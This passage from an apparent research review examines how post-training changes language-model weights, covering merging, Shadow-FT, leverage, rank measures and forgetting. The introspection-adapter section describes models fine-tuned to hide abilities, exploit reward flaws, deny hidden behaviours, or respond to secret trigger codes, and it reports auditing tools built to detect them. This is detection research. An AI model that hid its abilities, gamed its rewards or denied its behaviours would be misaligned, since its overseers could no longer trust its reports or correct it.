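This takes no more training than ordinary fine-tuning. They tested both methods on 2,000 general instruction examples, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The table gives average scores over 19 mathematics, programming and knowledge tests.

| Model | Untouched instruct | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shadow-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
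| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi-6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

Shadow-FT usually does better than ordinary fine-tuning, but often mainly because ordinary fine-tuning makes the model worse. Most of its gains over the untouched instruct model are between half a point and two points. It does worse than ordinary fine-tuning on Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B, although the paper claims consistent improvements. On Qwen2.5-32B, it scores higher on average but lower in mathematics when all the weights are trained (74.9 compared with 75.7).

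Specialized data gave larger differences. After LoRA training on programming examples, Qwen3-8B averaged 77.4 on the mathematics tests with Shadow-FT and 71.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 74.5 before training. Part of the gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 20.0% to 36.7%, which is only five more correct answers on a 30-problem test.

Wu and colleagues argue that the instruct model's existing behavior interferes with new learning. In their experiments, the instruct version of Qwen3-8B started training with a loss 22.6% higher than the base version's and gradients more than three times as large. Its loss was still 2.4% higher at the end.

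A test in the opposite direction gives this explanation some support. When the change from fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on medical reasoning was grafted onto the base model, the base model's average on five medical tests fell slightly, from 29.5% to 29.2%. Training the base model directly raised it to 30.1%, and grafting the resulting change onto the instruct model raised that model's score from 32.2% to 34.9%. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning the change on the base model, not from grafting itself. However, the differences are small, and many of the scores are close to chance.

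The size of the graft matters less than one might expect. Wu and colleagues multiplied the change by different factors before adding it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mathematics score | 56.2 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 59.9 | 57.9 |

Applying half the weight change gave about 85% of the full improvement, and the score stayed nearly flat up to one and a half times the change. Applying twice the change removed about half of the improvement.

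### Merging models trained separately

Merging adds the weight differences of several models to their shared starting point. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu et al.) compares five existing ways to merge pairs of mathematics models, including a plain average of the weights. It also proposes a new method, SAR-Merging, but tests it only on RL models. The table shows one RL pair and one SFT pair at each model size.

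| Pair | Test | Starting model | Two parents | Plain average | SAR-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RL | GSM8K | 86.0% | 87.3%, 90.8% | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| 7B, RL | MATH | 71.5% | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| 7B, SFT | GSM8K | 86.0% | 86.8%, 86.2% | 94.2% | – |
| 7B, SFT | MATH | 71.5% | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% | – |
| 1.5B, RL | GSM8K | 57.2% | 58.6%, 67.2% | 55.6% | 68.3% |
| 1.5B, RL | MATH | 33.9% | 52.8%, 67.5% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
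| 1.5B, SFT | GSM8K | 57.2% | 60.1%, 76.6% | 70.1% | – |
| 1.5B, SFT | MATH | 33.9% | 40.8%, 57.2% | 45.3% | – |

Averaging the two 7B RL models produced a model worse than the one they both started from. In each of the three 7B RL pairs, merging with any of the five existing methods gave scores below the parents' average on both tests. Merging the 7B SFT pair improved scores on both tests, and the merged model's GSM8K score was well above either parent's.

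The contrast between RL and SFT is not entirely clear. The merged 1.5B SFT model also scored below its parents' average on MATH, at 45.3% compared with 49.0%. In the 7B SFT pair, one parent had dropped to 45.5% on MATH during fine-tuning, so the merged model's 71.9% may mostly be a return to the starting model's 71.5%.

Some of the scores look unreliable. DeepCoder, a 1.5B programming model, scores 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K, so the grading program probably missed many of its answers. A merge that only changed how a model presents its answers could therefore appear to reduce the model's ability. The plain averages of two different 1.5B RL pairs also have identical scores on both tests, which suggests an error in the table.

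Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to fragile "shortcuts" that RL learns and to the nearly perpendicular updates described earlier. The perpendicular updates can't be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues also found cosines near zero between the weight differences of instruct models and those of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but they interpret this as a sign that different kinds of training occupy separate directions. If so, perpendicular updates should be easier to combine.

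SAR-Merging handles each weight according to how the two parents changed it:

1. If both parents moved the weight in the same direction, or only one moved it, add the changes.
2. If they moved it in opposite directions, keep only the change from the parent whose output is more sensitive to that weight. The method estimates this from squared gradients on a small set of example problems.
3. Among the weights that only one parent changed, apply DARE to the smaller changes.
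4. Scale the combined change and add it to the starting model.

In the 7B RL pair, removing the sensitivity rule lowered the MATH score from 70.8% to 63.5%. The two parents moved only 5.6% of the weights in opposite directions, so the rule applies to few weights. The method may have an advantage on GSM8K, because Wu and colleagues suggest using problems from that test to estimate sensitivity.

SAR-Merging did better than the existing methods in most comparisons, but merged models rarely matched their better parent. In the 7B pair, the merged model was slightly below the starting model on MATH. When Wu and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a programming model, the parents scored 32.9% and 36.6% on HumanEval, the plain average scored 15.2%, and the SAR-Merging model scored 30.9%.

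### Training a model to describe its own changes

The weight difference is a list of billions of numbers, so nobody can read off what it does. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe it in words. Their method, diff interpretation tuning (DIT), works as follows:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each with a known change in behaviour.
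2. Train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes it answer a question about its own change correctly.
3. Add the same adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask the question.

The adapter changes how the fine-tuned model answers, but it doesn't take the weight difference as an input. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds to the weights or to the model's internal states.

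In one experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each copy to mention a secret topic, such as basketball, whenever a prompt began with a particular three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76 without seeing the code, while asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21. The adapter still scored at least 4.58 when an invisible character replaced the code. In another experiment, adapters summarized the news stories that a model had trained on, scoring 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

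The method works only within narrow limits. The topic adapter scored only 1.25 on Qwen3-4B models trained on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Adapters trained to report the secret code failed on all 100 test copies of each of the five models. Most of the tests used very small LoRA changes, though the topic adapter was also tested on full fine-tuning, where it worked well for Gemma3-4B but less well for Qwen3-4B.

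In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and to many kinds of behaviour. They also added a DPO stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and are trained to deny them. An AI investigator with access to the adapter and ten guesses per model identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

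On new behaviours of familiar kinds, the accuracy of the reports rose with model size, from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. But on AuditBench, adapters for the 14B model gave correct descriptions at most about 10% of the time, so accuracy on familiar kinds of change poorly predicts accuracy on others.

The main weakness is that the adapters tend to report behaviours from their training data even when a model doesn't have them. Of the reports on two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% mentioned such hiding, compared with 15.8% of the reports on similar models that weren't hiding anything. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, the adapter found 16 of 52 behaviours, but never the underlying goal of getting high rewards.

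In all these experiments, researchers implanted the behaviours deliberately. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 213 fine-tuned models that people had shared on Hugging Face. They measured how each model's willingness to answer harmful requests had changed, then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. Their adapter processes the output of the original weights and the effect of the fine-tuning separately.

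The table shows its accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The baseline always gives the most common answer in that data.

| Model family | Type of request | Adapter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Familiar | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | Familiar | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | New | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | New | 51.9% | 51.0% |

With new types of request, a standard adapter did worse than the baseline on both families. The improved adapter's eight-point lead on Qwen3-14B is uncertain because the test set included only about a tenth of the 213 models. Each family therefore had roughly ten models and four new types of request, or about 40 cases. Unintended side effects of ordinary fine-tuning are thus much harder to read from a model than behaviours that researchers implanted on purpose.

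## How much behaviour a small weight change carries

A weight change of well under 1% can alter a model's output considerably, so the size of the change is a poor guide to how much post-training has changed the model's behaviour. There is also serious evidence for the opposite view, that the weights change little because post-training does little. Base models already contain much of the knowledge, and at least some of the mechanisms, that their instruct models use.

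### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples, and the resulting model, LIMA, followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment training teaches it which format to use with people. Later results seemed to support this. Lin and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions with a well-designed prompt and no weight changes, and RL can raise mathematics scores by training as few as 13 parameters.

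The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task:

complexity = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which the program P can use without counting them toward its length, and δ is the target score. The program must contain everything else it needs, such as a prompt, training examples or a LoRA adapter. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that a base model lets short programs reach the target score on many difficult tasks.

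The three base models tested had 3 to 32 billion weights and scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of about 545 bytes raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs of a little over a megabyte.

Post-training shortened the programs further. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. But the post-training data included the training material for both tests, which could explain part of the effect. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K for the 3B model, so none of the programs they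 tried on that base model matched the post-trained model's best score.

Critics of the hypothesis have made a similar point. Raghavendra et al. and Lambert found that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more post-training, which they would not expect if the abilities were already in the pretrained model. Vergara-Browne et al. answer that a short program can be enough to get a good score, even if getting the best possible score takes far more information.

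A short program can also change behaviour a lot. A one-line prompt to answer only in French takes up a few dozen bytes and changes nearly every word a model writes. Evidence that a few kilobytes are enough therefore supports the claim that the base model already had the abilities, but we can infer little from it about how differently the two models behave.

### Answers the base model could already give

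In 2025, Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning (RL) mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. They compared RL-trained models with their base models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when k was large.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that generates each answer with both models:

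1. Both models process the text so far and assign probabilities to the next token.
2. If they have the same likeliest token, the program samples the next token from the base model's probabilities.
3. If their likeliest tokens differ, the program uses the RL model's.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
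| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The RL model's lead disappears by 256 attempts. Luck may account for some of this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

The hybrid used the RL model's token at only about 4% of positions, yet it recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain on a single attempt in the main experiment. Making the base model start its answer with "Alright", as the RL model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. These results suggest that the base model can produce most of a good answer itself once something steers it.

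The RL model supplied only 4% of the hybrid's tokens, but that was about 250 tokens in an average answer of 6,217, and each one affected what the base model wrote next. Simple rules could not replace these tokens. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions to imitate the way the RL model checks its work, the base model's score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

They also tested whether RL merely sharpens the base model's output distribution. Power sampling does this without training, by favouring whole answers that already have high probability under the base model. It recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain in three models on MATH, but on AIME, a harder test, it gave no consistent improvement over always picking the base model's most likely token. Sharpening therefore does not reproduce the effect of RL, at least with this method and these answer lengths.

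### Reports of new abilities

Other researchers report that RL can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported this in *ProRL* for unusually long RL training, and Yuan and colleagues reported that models learn new skills by combining old ones. Of the RL models that Zhu and colleagues measured, a ProRL model had the largest share of changed weights.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that RL improves a model on small sub-tasks it can already solve some of the time, and that the model then combines these skills into solutions the base model did not produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the reward provides nothing to learn from if every attempt at a hard problem fails, and argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

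The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in about 4% of attempts. RL has added no new step, but the model can now solve a problem it had practically no chance of solving before.

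### The same circuits in both models

Similar mechanisms in the base and post-trained models would also suggest that post-training changes little. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how instruct models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

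Ahmad and colleagues gradually replaced the values of these neurons with the values they take for a matching statement of the opposite truth value. As they did so, other neurons that normally push against the correct verdict, which they call counterweights, pushed against it less and eventually supported it. The same neurons responded in the same way in the base models. For example, the contribution of Qwen2.5-7B's main counterweight rose from −4.9 to +7.2 in the base model and from −5.8 to +8.7 in the instruct model.

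This circuit existed before post-training, but post-training strengthened its effect. By the paper's measure, the overall verdict was three to seven times as strong in the instruct models. The test covers only one simple task and only statements that both models judge correctly, so it can't show whether post-training builds new circuits for tasks that the base model fails.

### A random update of the same size

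The evidence so far is about where a model's abilities come from. Whether a small weight change can have a large effect is a separate question, and a random change of the same size tests it directly.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* used this control to check a 2025 argument by Wu and colleagues, who proposed a method for editing weight differences called Timber. They had found that post-training barely changes the effective rank of a model's weight matrices, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Effective rank is a smoothed count of the directions in which a matrix acts:

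effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

Each qᵢ is one singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

The control adds random numbers to every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, scaled so that each matrix changes as much as it did in real post-training. The table shows the effect on GSM8K. The base and instruct models were tested with different prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable.

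| Model | GSM8K | Change in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base with random update, two draws | 4.1%, 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
| Base with random directions and the real update's singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct (base with the real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct with random update | 11.9% | not reported |

The random update nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve these problems, while the real one produced a working assistant. Across seven base and instruct pairs, neither kind of update changed the effective rank by more than 0.5%.

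We therefore can't tell from an unchanged effective rank whether post-training is superficial, though the control doesn't show that it is deep either. Effective rank depends only on a matrix's singular values, but what the matrix does also depends on its directions. Rotating all of its output directions would change its outputs but leave every singular value the same. A small update also has little effect on the large singular values, which make up most of the total.

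Even a test of the model's output, such as perplexity, can mislead. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, it was 18.1 for the base model, 33.1 after a random update and 50.1 for the instruct model. The instruct model works as an assistant but scores worse than the models ruined by random updates, because post-training made it worse at continuing plain text.

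### What the shape of an update reveals

The same paper tested whether the rank of the update shows what a model has learned. It compared fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B using two measures of rank. One counts the singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. The other, stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest, so it is low when one direction dominates. The paper gives both as shares of the highest possible rank.

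| Update | Directions above 1% | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% |
| Training on Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| Training on Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% |
| Training on scrambled Wikipedia text | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| Random matrix | 99.6% | 43.6% |

All the updates look almost random by the first measure but clearly structured by the second, with a few strong directions and many weak ones. Neither measure distinguishes instruction training from the other kinds of training. The most concentrated update came from training on scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies.

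The two DPO runs are the clearest case, because their updates had the same size and almost the same shape but different effects on behaviour. After training on real preferences, the model chose the better answer in 65% of new pairs. After training with half the preferences swapped, it did so in 51%, about what chance would give.

The weight changes from two runs with real preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.084, compared with 0.040 between a real run and the swapped run that used the same pairs. Both values are low, and the two real runs shared 16% of their training pairs, so the difference is only weak evidence that learning the preferences left a recognizable trace in the weights.

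### Leverage

The random-update test gives only one size of change and one model. Shiromani turned the same idea into a measure called leverage:

leverage = KL divergence caused by the update / average KL divergence caused by random updates of the same size

A leverage of 1 means that the update changes the model's next-token probabilities as much as a random update would. To avoid errors from measuring tiny differences, Shiromani calculates the curvature of the KL divergence at the starting weights instead of moving the weights. The calculation applies the quadratic Fisher formula from earlier to both the real update and the random ones.

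Since the divergence grows with the square of the distance, an update with a leverage of 100 has the same effect as a random update ten times its size. The last column of the table uses this rule to convert the published figures for Olmo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and Zephyr 7B.

| Training stage | Relative change | Leverage | Random change with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 | 33–37% |
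| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 | 35–39% |
| RL from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 | 2.5–3.4% |
| DPO | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 | 2.2–13% |
| RL after DPO | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 | 1.6–2.8% |

DPO moves the weights by roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of their norm, and SFT moves them by more than 10%. A DPO update affects the output as much as a random change of 2% to 13% of the norm would. SFT still changes the output more than DPO does, but the gap is much smaller than the distances suggest. The equivalent random change is only a rough estimate for SFT and pretraining, because the quadratic formula used to calculate it becomes unreliable for large changes.

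Leverage measures how much the output changes, not whether it improves. Pretraining builds a useful model, yet in the table it changed the output about as much as would random noise of the same size, which ruins a model.

### Why the signs of the changes matter

The effect of an update depends heavily on which weights rise and which fall. Shiromani kept the size and position of every change but chose the signs at random. This made the calculated effect on the output 264 to 9,844 times smaller for the RL and DPO updates in the table, but only three to four times smaller for SFT. The size and position of the changes therefore don't account for most of what an RL or DPO update does.

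The same calculation predicts how well a model survives DARE. If p is the share of changes that DARE drops and s is the factor by which random signs reduce the effect, then:

damage from dropping ≈ p / ((1 − p) × s)

Damage is the KL divergence that DARE causes, as a percentage of the divergence that the whole update causes. For the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, s is 474. Dropping 90% of the weight changes should cause 1.9% damage, and the measured damage was 2.0%. Dropping 99% should cause 21%, and the measured damage was 22%. For an SFT update with an s of 3.5, dropping 90% should cause about 260% damage, which is far beyond the range where DARE works.

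### Leverage falls as the weights move further

The released stages differ in both training method and how far the weights moved, so Shiromani also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and DPO and measured leverage during training. Leverage fell as the weights moved further from their starting point. In one SFT run, it dropped from 267 to 35 as the relative weight change grew from 0.024% to 0.13%. Leverage was roughly proportional to the distance moved raised to a power between −0.7 and −1.7 in SFT, and between −0.3 and −1.2 in DPO.

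If the power is −1, doubling the distance halves the leverage, so the KL divergence doubles instead of quadrupling. Weight changes early in training therefore have the largest effect for their size.

Much of the gap between SFT and DPO in the table therefore comes from how far each moved the weights. When the relative change was 0.1% in both, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. RL was an exception, with leverage staying between about 200 and 320 in short GRPO runs on the same model.

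Leverage also depends on the training recipe. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B with its published recipe and got a distance and leverage within 4% of the released model's. A plainer recipe gave five to six times less leverage at the same distance. Most of the difference came from combining a larger batch with a loss that averages over an answer's length.

### What precision does to leverage

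Rounding weights during training has very different effects from rounding them afterwards. The repeated DPO runs kept 32-bit master weights during training. Rounding the final weights to bf16 returned about 48% of them to their starting values but had little effect on how the update changed the output, with leverage changing by only 3%.

Training directly in bf16 did more harm, freezing between 36% and 99% of the weights in the Qwen2.5-0.5B runs, depending on the learning rate. At the same distance, the resulting updates had 1.8 to 7.3 times less leverage than those trained with 32-bit master weights. At low learning rates, only the smallest weights could move, so training could not make the combinations of changes that would have affected the output most.

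### Forgetting depends on the output more than on the weights

Post-training can also make a model worse at things it could already do. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL usually causes less of this forgetting than SFT, even when both reach the same performance on the new task. They then looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets.

Running enough experiments on language models was too expensive, so the researchers trained a three-layer network to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different solutions were possible. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve fitted to each measurement explained (R²).

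| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original to the new model (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

In the language models, the forward KL divergence measured on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting on the old one. The paper gives R² values for the weight measurements only in the digit task, so it's unclear how large the gap between the two predictors is in language models.

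The low Fisher-weighted figure is surprising because Fisher information is meant to show which weight changes affect the output. If the weighting treated each weight separately, as is common, it would miss the combined effect of many changes, which accounts for most of the influence RL and DPO updates have relative to their size.

Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends more on the outputs a model is trained to produce than on the training method. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct set of labels closest to the original network's probabilities, and SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the second test, SFT on data generated by an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL.

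RL probably has an advantage because it starts from answers the model already gives. On chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, worked about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which used other models' good and bad answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger KL divergence on a new task damages old abilities.

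### Two models from the same base

Comparing two models that different developers post-trained differently from the same base also tests whether similar weights mean similar behaviour. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, memory loss between conversations and human oversight. Two of the models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Nous Research's Hermes 3, are such a pair.

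Across the 15 outcomes, the two models' preferences correlated at only 0.05. Llama's preferences were much closer to those of unrelated models, correlating at 0.60 with DeepSeek's and 0.57 with GPT's. However, only 37.1% of Hermes's answers were usable, and its preferences correlated weakly with those of every other model, at 0.26 or less, so the 0.05 correlation may be mostly noise. If the data were reliable, this result would be strong evidence that post-training determines such preferences.

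Among the five models with complete data, 87.6% of the variation in preferences between models depended on the question format. Hung did not measure how far apart the weights of Llama and Hermes are, so comparing the two models can't show how much a weight change of a given size affects behaviour.

### Weight change and test scores

Across the eight base and instruct pairs, Wang found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean relative weight change and the gain on MMLU. Scores rose by 5 to 9 points in Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama 3.2 models, whose weights changed most. They barely changed or fell slightly in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the two larger Qwen2.5 models, whose weights changed least.

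With only eight pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.97. The three models with the largest gains have at most 3 billion weights and come from two developers, so model size or training recipe could explain both the weight changes and the gains. Wang used only 30 questions per subject, which adds an uncertainty of about 1.2 points to each score. Wang warns against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

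MMLU is also a poor measure of what post-training is for. In Llama-3.1-8B, a weight change of about 4.5% raised the MMLU score only slightly but more than doubled the IFEval score.
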